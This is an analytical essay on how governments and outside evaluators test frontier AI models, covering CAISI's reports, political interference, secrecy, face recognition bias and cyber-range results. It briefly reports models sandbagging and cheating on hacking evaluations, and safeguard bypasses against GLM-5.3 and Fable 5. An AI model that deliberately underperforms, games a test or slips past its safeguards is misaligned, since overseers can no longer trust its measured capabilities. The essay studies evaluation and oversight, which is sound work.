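CAISI's charts include a shaded band around the trend line. The band shows where the line itself could plausibly lie, assuming progress is linear. The range in which the next model will probably fall is wider, so a single model can land outside the band even if the trend hasn't changed.

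Forecasts take almost no extra work once the measurements exist, and they don't require the next model's developer to cooperate. They give a ministry a reason to start fixing its networks now. But a forecast can't show whether a particular model has weak safeguards, and a buyer shouldn't choose a product based on a forecast.

### Making developers wait

Testers would have more time if developers released their models later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Clark, who works for Anthropic, reports that developers would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release, and that the scheme could become formal once its tests had proved reliable. Anthropic has made similar proposals, and Clark sees a consensus forming in the industry.

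A wait allows time to act on a bad result before the public has the model, and for trusted defenders to repair software, as the partners who tested Mythos Preview did. The main drawback is that everyone else has to use older models. At the rate of progress in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report, delaying every release by a month would leave users with models whose odds of solving a given task were about 28% lower. Hassabis's version may also be less independent, because an industry body may hesitate to hold back a product that one of its members badly wants to sell.

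How long a developer waits before releasing a model's weights should depend on what testers can do in that time. CAISI needed 34 days to report on GLM-5.3, so its report would have come first only if Z.ai had held back the weights about three weeks longer. Even then, the model might have come out with the same weaknesses. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, even though Z.ai had set aside two weeks to strengthen them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but any user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. A longer wait would have helped mainly by giving defenders more time to patch their systems.

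## Who controls the measurer and who sees the results

A government can test a model in time and still suppress the results. NIST had this problem long before AI. In 1953, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Secretary forced out its director over tests of a powder for car batteries.

### The battery additive affair

The powder was AD-X2, a mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates that Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold as a way to revive worn-out batteries. The Bureau had already found such powders ineffective, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history. Ritchie insisted his was different, and over several years he persuaded many members of Congress to take up his case.

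In 1952 the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's procedure. Staff put the powder in half of the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. Ritchie still rejected the result. He objected to a change in the rules for adding water, which Astin thought they had settled but had never put in writing.

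Sinclair Weeks became Commerce Secretary in early 1953, in an administration that had promised to help small business. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. A week later Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

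Weeks was wrong about the powder, but he had a case. Physics Today reported at the time that he cited a private company's field tests, which he said made the customers' praise credible. He also saw that the Bureau had more power than its legal authority suggested. It couldn't ban a product, but the Post Office had relied on its tests to mark Ritchie's mail as fraudulent, and a small firm had little hope of winning a technical argument with a government laboratory. An AI developer could make the same complaint about an unfavorable result from CAISI.

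After the dismissal, a critical column ran in about 300 newspapers, scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks agreed to this on 17 April, one day before the resignation was due to take effect, and fully reinstated Astin in August.

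The Academy's committee reported on 30 October that the Bureau's testing was "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The report vindicated Astin's science after he had already been fully reinstated in August, the date given by both NIST's history and Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) instead places the reinstatement after the report.

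The law did little to protect him, since he served at the president's pleasure. The Bureau had other sources of strength:

- Its founding legislation provided for a Visiting Committee of outside scientists. When Weeks asked the committee to suggest candidates for director, it unanimously urged him to keep Astin.
- The government needed its staff. About 2,000 of them worked on weapons, and a senior official warned that losing them would set back the guided missile programme.
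- It had already published its findings, so other scientists knew what Weeks was trying to withdraw and could judge it for themselves.

Staff also protected the evidence. When the department told the Bureau's publications chief to burn its circular on battery additives, he got the order changed so that the copies were locked away instead. The head of the photographic laboratory copied the underlying data.

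The Bureau's victory was incomplete. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order against Ritchie, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its first complaint against him in 1956. The ban on distributing the circular apparently never ended. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) carries a notice that only the Commerce Department may release it to the public. The Bureau kept its director, but it eventually gave up testing commercial products, the kind of work that had got him into trouble.

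### What happened at CAISI in 2026

Much of what the public knows about CAISI's difficulties in 2026 comes from anonymous officials, so it matters which facts are supported by a document or a named spokesman.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its technology. Both accounts could be true, but the department never explained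 its change of mind, and only Fall's selection is on the record.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the article, unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, and nobody has published a written order.

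Two letters from Congress both rely on press reports, so they do not settle the matter. Senator Budd's office cited the Wall Street Journal article in its June letter. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why Burns and Fall left, why CAISI removed material about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Transformer reports that the removed web section covered agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

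**The second departure.** Named Commerce spokespeople confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had announced Fall as the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Khanna's letter treats Fall as another director ousted by the White House, but the public evidence does not show that Fall was ousted. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

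In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this and adds a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about when Burns lost the job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

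People in different positions give similar accounts, so some shift of control is likely. Its form is less clear, since three people moving to another office is a smaller step than a whole centre taking instructions. Some people see advantages in the change, because a testing centre close to the president might get more attention and money.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents. The refusal is among the year's best-supported events because The Information obtained the office's letter stating it.

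If the reports about Cairncross are right, the official who defends the voluntary scheme and wants companies to stay in it also helps direct the people who test their models. This is a problem even if he acts in good faith, because a harsh finding about an important participant would make it harder for him to defend the scheme.

### What stopped and what continued

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that it didn't stop publishing altogether. The table separates the kinds of result.

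| Kind of output | Before June 2026 | June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on Chinese open-weight models | DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship | Public for DeepSeek in 2025 | Reportedly no longer public |
| Scores of American models, for comparison | Public | Public in July |
| Separate reports on American models | Two in 2024, with the British institute | None known |
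| Results of the NSA-led hacking benchmark | Benchmark did not exist | Classified |
| Guidance on how to test | Public | Public, including the November draft on uplift |

CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The public had reports on only a handful of models by then, so most of the missing results date from before the reported June order. The centre's confidentiality agreements with developers better explain that gap. The order, if officials gave it, may have blocked reports that CAISI would otherwise have published, but CAISI's silence about American models began earlier.

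Developers receive CAISI's findings about their own models, and evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests, sometimes in classified settings, according to a May notice from NIST (2026). Hospitals, software buyers and most university researchers don't see these results.

The July report on GLM-5.2 gave hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so officials evidently don't think such scores for powerful American models are always too sensitive to publish. But the public doesn't get a full report on one of these models that covers its weaknesses as well as its lead over a Chinese rival.

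The missing propaganda results are harder to explain. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and publish the findings "as appropriate". In its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI found that the company's model repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models did. More results like that would help American companies, so a wish to protect them can't explain the omission. CAISI may have prioritised tests of hacking, or officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but no public evidence favours either explanation.

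### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A published score can help an attacker choose a model, but how much it helps depends on whether the attacker can get that model. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so its hacking score is useful to a criminal. Mythos Preview's score was much less useful while Anthropic controlled who could run it. CAISI has therefore published more about the models that attackers can get most easily. It still has a good reason to do so, because attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, while a hospital with two security staff probably can't and needs the warning.

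Publishing the details of a test can be more dangerous than publishing the scores, as in the encryption episode described earlier. If CAISI found a sentence that reliably switched off a commercial model's safeguards, publishing it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model until the developer fixed the fault.

Secrecy also helps CAISI get access. A company that can refuse to hand over a model may do so if it expects CAISI to publish a bad review. Publishing all results could therefore leave the government knowing less than it does now. The case for secrecy is weaker for open-weight models and products already on sale, because CAISI can get those without the developer's help.

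Secrecy leaves buyers with less information. A federal office comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with an American one can read how GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, but may have to rely on the American developer for an equally detailed account of its own product. Secrecy also makes scientific errors more likely to go uncorrected. Outsiders could question CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind only because the centre had published the tests and scores. Nobody outside government can check a classified benchmark this way. Congress is less informed too, since a senator and a congressman had to cite newspapers when they asked what a small federal office was doing.

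Delayed publication is one of several arrangements between full publication and secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. CAISI could publish a model's scores when the model goes on sale and hold back the working attacks until the developer has fixed the flaws they exploit. Delay is less useful for an open-weight model, because people will keep running the faulty version after the developer fixes it.

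CAISI could also report in a public summary that, for instance, a model can take over a small, undefended network but failed against a defended one. A hospital could act on that finding, and an attacker would learn no method from it. But outsiders couldn't check the summary for mistakes, so someone with clearance would have to review the full report. Congressional committees could receive it as a classified annex, as the five Democratic senators proposed for the testing framework.

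The easiest reform would be a public register of every evaluation, with its date, its subject and the reason for withholding any results. CAISI could leave out the name of an unreleased model until launch. A partial record can mislead even when every published figure is correct. Suppose that the safeguards of 40 models block 70% of malicious requests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the institute publishes only the better half, the published average will be about 78%. With a register, readers would at least know that 20 reports were missing and could treat that average with caution.

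### Other ways to protect a measurer

A law that gives an agency's head a fixed term may do little to protect that person from being fired. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her to a four-year term, but the law let the president remove her early.

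The bureau's routines survived the dismissal of its commissioner. It announces release dates long in advance, so a missing report would be obvious within minutes. Career staff calculate the estimates by published methods, and the commissioner doesn't choose the number. In September 2025, a month after the dismissal, the bureau published a preliminary estimate that employment in March had been 911,000 lower than it had reported. That was worse news than the report that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The dismissal may still do less visible damage, for instance if capable people no longer want the post or businesses stop answering surveys they distrust.

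CAISI has no calendar of this kind. It can hold back a finished report without outsiders knowing that the report exists. CAISI doesn't control when models arrive, so it couldn't easily promise a monthly report, but it could commit to publishing, within a fixed number of days, at least a summary of its findings on every released model it has tested.

UK AISI is in some ways less independent than CAISI looks on paper. It is part of a government department and answers to ministers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. But by summer 2025 the government had postponed its AI bill. A statute could give the institute a duty to publish and a director whom ministers can't casually replace. If it also made testing compulsory, companies could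 no longer respond to a bad report by withdrawing access.

Even without a statute, UK AISI publishes detailed results about American models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. It also discloses a set-up error that had given the models extra access at the start. Some of this was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, though a finding that its models are powerful also helps promote them. The report weakens the claim that such results must stay secret, but it doesn't show what UK AISI would do with a finding that embarrassed its own ministers.

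Private evaluators have started to work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

The first results show both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. An evaluator controlled by the company would be unlikely to have published that criticism. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,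 saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check the main reasons for METR's estimate.

OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It is harder to influence four assessors than one. The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where text was redacted but won't know which questions the scope excluded.

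The comparison with banks is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't end the visit. The examiner's ratings are confidential, but they go to an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings but can't order changes, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. For most American models, CAISI keeps its findings confidential and has no power to act on them. That confidentiality is harder to defend than the bank examiner's, because a bank regulator has both the power and the duty to act on what it learns.

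### How anyone could tell that findings had changed

Withholding results, altering them and failing to investigate are different faults, and they leave different evidence. Most of CAISI's results are not public, but no public evidence shows that anyone has altered one. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that this could happen, which is reasonable given the reported line to the White House. The closest thing to a known case of political withholding at NIST is the ARIA red-teaming exercise mentioned earlier, and calling it political depends on press reports about the motive.

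The best evidence that a report was altered would be two versions of it. If a draft said that a model's safeguards failed in 60% of attempts, and the published version said only that they "could be improved", investigators could ask who made the change and why. Editors also remove material for good reasons, such as to avoid publicizing a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Cuts would be more suspicious if they removed criticism but not praise, or if they followed a call from the developer.

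Something similar happened in the AD-X2 affair. Late in 1952 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the powder, and the staff of a Senate committee issued a press release on the results. The release included a consultant's claim that the tests supported the manufacturer "beyond reasonable doubt", but left out a comment by one of the MIT team, who said he couldn't link the powder's effects to any benefit in a battery's normal use. People discovered the omission because the full MIT report existed and its authors could speak about it. CAISI's staff may not be able to speak as freely about classified work or a company's confidential model.

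NIST could make later changes to a report detectable by using hash functions, which it already standardises. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma produces a different string. CAISI could publish the string for each report on the day its scientists sign it off. If the government released the report years later, anyone could recompute the string and check whether the text had changed. CAISI would have to add random characters to the document before hashing it, so that nobody could work out a short result by trying likely versions. The method would not force anyone to publish a report or detect pressure on the scientists before they signed it.

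Independent repetition is another check. Suppose CAISI and an outside laboratory ran the same tests on ten American models with the same settings. Random errors should make CAISI's score higher about half the time. If it were higher for all ten models, chance alone would be unlikely to be the explanation, since it would produce that result only once in 1,024 sets of ten. A difference in software could still be responsible, so investigators would need evidence such as emails or drafts before they accused anyone of favouritism.

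Motive is the hardest part to prove. CAISI publishes its reports on Chinese models and keeps those on American models confidential, which could be a way to protect American industry or could simply be honoring confidentiality agreements. American open-weight models could help separate the two explanations, because CAISI can test them without anyone's permission. It used one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a point of comparison in its first DeepSeek report. If CAISI found serious weaknesses in such a model and didn't publish them, but did publish the same weaknesses in a Chinese model, confidentiality agreements could not explain the difference.

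## What a measurement can and cannot settle for a regulator

An honest, published test result may settle only a small part of a regulator's decision. Face recognition is a useful example because NIST has published detailed error rates for it and British police have had to act on similar tests.

### Two errors and one threshold

A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the program reports a match if the score reaches it. A false match occurs when the program matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better program or better photographs.

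Whether a false match or a false non-match is worse depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, a false non-match usually means the traveller has to try again, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under investigation, and a false non-match can leave an offender unidentified.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the NIST study that Whittlestone and Clark held up as an example, compared the rates of both errors across different groups of people. The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, so the researchers kept each algorithm's threshold the same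 for every group.

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gap between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | Less than 3 times |
| Groups with the highest rates | West and East African and East Asian people (application photos); American Indians (mugshots) | Asian people and American Indians (mugshots); people born in Africa and the Caribbean (border photos) |
| Women compared with men | 2 to 5 times higher | Often higher, with many exceptions |
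| Effect of good photographs | Gaps remain | Errors and gaps shrink |

The algorithms differed a great deal. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and a few developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches. A general statement that face recognition is or isn't biased therefore gives little help to a buyer, who normally installs only one algorithm. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test that algorithm on their own images.

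They also found that people often cited research on a different task as evidence about face recognition. The Gender Shades project tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. A high error rate for Black women on that task doesn't measure how often a recognition program mistakes one Black woman for another.

### Large ratios and small rates

The study's readers drew opposite conclusions from it. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reports that US Customs and Border Protection defended its use of facial recognition. SIA (2020), the security industry's trade association, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on a mugshot database had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. Rates below 1% can still differ a hundredfold between groups, for example if one group's rate is 0.0001% and another's is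 0.01%.

How much a low false match rate matters depends on how many comparisons the operator makes. Suppose a search compares one photograph with 10,000 others, all of people from the same group. If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, about 1% of searches will produce a wrong match. At a rate 100 times higher, about 63% will (1 − 0.9999^10,000). That difference would matter a great deal to someone whose face resembles a suspect's, though hardly at all to someone unlocking a phone. Some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so their operators need to measure the error rate of whole searches.

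NIST still publishes results on these gaps in *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables were last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then reports the best and worst rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

The tables summarize inequality in several ways, and a buyer has to choose between them. Suppose algorithm X's false match rate ranges from 1 to 50 per million between groups, and algorithm Y's from 10 to 100. Y looks fairer by the ratio of worst to best, which is 10 for Y and 50 for X. But the worst-off group under X has half the false match rate of the worst-off group under Y. NIST can calculate both figures, but the choice between them depends on whether the buyer cares more about equality or about the people who fare worst.

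### What the police did with their results

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has tested facial recognition systems that British police use. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST that their algorithm was strong. They asked NPL to test how the algorithm performed in their own operations, which include scanning crowds for people on a watchlist.

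NPL found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reports. At that setting, a watchlist of 10,000 faces would produce a false match for about one passer-by in 6,000. At 0.58 and 0.56, the system made more false matches, and significantly more of them involved Black people, according to Biometric Update. The same algorithm could therefore pass or fail a bias test depending on the threshold the police choose.

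A finding of "no statistically significant difference" is also weaker than it sounds. With a much larger watchlist of 178,000 faces, NPL recorded only eight false matches at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62. Suppose a third of the people scanned were Black. If the system had no bias, four or more of the eight false matches would still involve Black people about a quarter of the time. If the true false match rate for Black people were double everyone else's, we would expect four of the eight to involve them, so a test with eight errors could easily miss a doubling.

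NPL's later test of the Police National Database had more serious consequences. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the database's 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). If the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. But DIGIT gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For people who aren't in the database, those rates would produce wrong matches in 4 of every 10,000 searches for white people and 550 of every 10,000 for Black people.

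Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

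Neither percentage shows how many of the lost leads were correct. If NPL's false positive rates applied at the old setting, wrong matches could explain only a small part of the 42-point drop, and the police must have lost many true matches when the threshold was raised. But blurred CCTV images may produce far more false matches than NPL's test did. Checking a sample of the lost leads could have shown how many were correct. The number of leads is a poor measure of success by itself, since lowering the threshold increases it even if every extra lead is wrong.

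The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. But Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in this skill and that some perform poorly, so the error rate of the human check needs to be measured too. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match.

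The public and the data regulator heard about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant demographic variation, and has asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

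NPL's measurements established how often the algorithm made each error, for whom and at which threshold, but they couldn't settle how many innocent people the police should be allowed to investigate to find one more offender. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable gap between groups for any use of biometrics.

Some legislators have restricted face recognition without relying on error rates. In May 2019, seven months before NIST published its study, San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using the technology. The EU's AI Act bars police from using live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't lift either ban, because one objection to face recognition is that even a perfect system would let the state follow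 everybody.

### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

NIST can calculate a face recognition program's false match rate because the program has only one task and NIST knows which photographs show the same person. But nobody has a list of everything a general-purpose model might do, or of every way to ask for it. A success in a test proves the model has a capability under the test's conditions, provided it didn't cheat. A failure may mean the model lacks the capability, or that the testers didn't draw it out.

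Testers can miss a capability by stopping a test too early. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes which tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving. According to UK AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts at the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Most runs of some older models were stopped at 10 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have learned less about what any of the models could do.

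A model might also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. A model's successes need checking as well, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Repeating a test helps less than people often expect. If a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

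p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

"Failure" here means the event the tester is worried about, such as a safeguard letting through a dangerous request. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300, it could still be about 1%, since a model with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in 20. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a safeguard would still let through about a thousand of every million dangerous requests.

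The trials also have to be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose a tester tries 30 dangerous requests in ten wordings each. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction makes the 300 trials equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to over 5%.

Attackers create a bigger problem, because the bound is an average over the kinds of request that the testers tried. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for a kind that the testers didn't try, and will use it repeatedly once they find one that works. Clean trials with known methods can't bound the failure rate for an unknown method, however many trials are run.

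Failed attempts to get a model to do something dangerous are still useful evidence if the testers tried hard. UK AISI has published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The template is part of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A regulator can question each step of the argument, for example by asking whether the testers had enough computing power or whether the tasks were easier than a real attack.

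### The December test of OpenAI's models

UK AISI's test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, mentioned earlier, is an example of strong evidence for a capability. Unlike the designers of earlier networks, Zero Energy's designers hadn't planted a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered areas for office work, network management and research. The models started with a network connection but no passwords. They were told to recover an administrator's password hash from the research area, but not how to do it.

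Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, though it would be lower if the unfinished runs counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

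OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, and UK AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is good evidence for the second way. The models had only a goal, and they designed experiments and built tools to reach it. It is much weaker evidence for the first, because a single simulated network can't represent many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a test closer to the first definition, on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular classed as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. (It solved only 30% of the medium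 ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what a model finds difficult.)

Several differences from real life made the attack on Zero Energy easier:

- The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. A 15-hour attack would give defenders time to notice, if anyone was watching.
- A fault in the router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.
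- The testers had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, but this may not have made it easier to attack. Real companies have careless employees and forgotten old machines, which often help attackers.

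OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results can't show how often an ordinary customer could get this kind of help. They are more relevant to what would happen if someone stole the model or bypassed the safeguards. UK AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could produce stronger results, so these results aren't an upper limit.

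For some decisions, this uncertainty doesn't matter much. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, argues that frontier models have changed the risks for all organisations. Using better passwords and installing software updates promptly are worthwhile even if a defended network would have stopped both models. A decision to block the models' sale would need answers to the questions that UK AISI left open, starting with how well the safeguards work. UK AISI could answer some of them by fixing the router, adding defenders and running the test again. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) promises tests of other laboratories' models.

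### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody.

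Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, according to a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The government hasn't published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests it was probably a private notice under the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department often sends such notices to chip exporters but had never imposed one this broad.

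Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When the company later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

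This comparison is a strong argument against the order, since taking one model offline prevents little if a dozen others can do the same harm. But the evidence for the comparison comes mostly from the company whose product was at stake, with some outside support. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many security experts who had seen the Amazon report thought other models could do some of these things and that the government had overreacted.

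The comparison also can't rule out that the technique could unlock more than Amazon's examples show. Anthropic concluded that it exposed none of the model's most dangerous abilities, but a more determined attacker might have got further with it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the risk might justify government intervention. The public evidence shows that one technique got past them for some tasks, but not that they were easy to bypass for dangerous ones.

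Outsiders can therefore judge the order's scope and speed, and can reasonably doubt that the reported flaws alone justified it. But they can't tell whether officials had other evidence, or whether it mattered that the company was Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. CAISI's tests might have helped answer the technical questions, but they seem to have had little influence on the decision.

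The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reports. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers regained access the next day.

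By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't give the number of trials. By the rule above, supporting that claim would take about 300 trials with no failures, or more if a few attempts got through. The post adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its findings give little support to the original order, but the public has only Anthropic's account of those findings.

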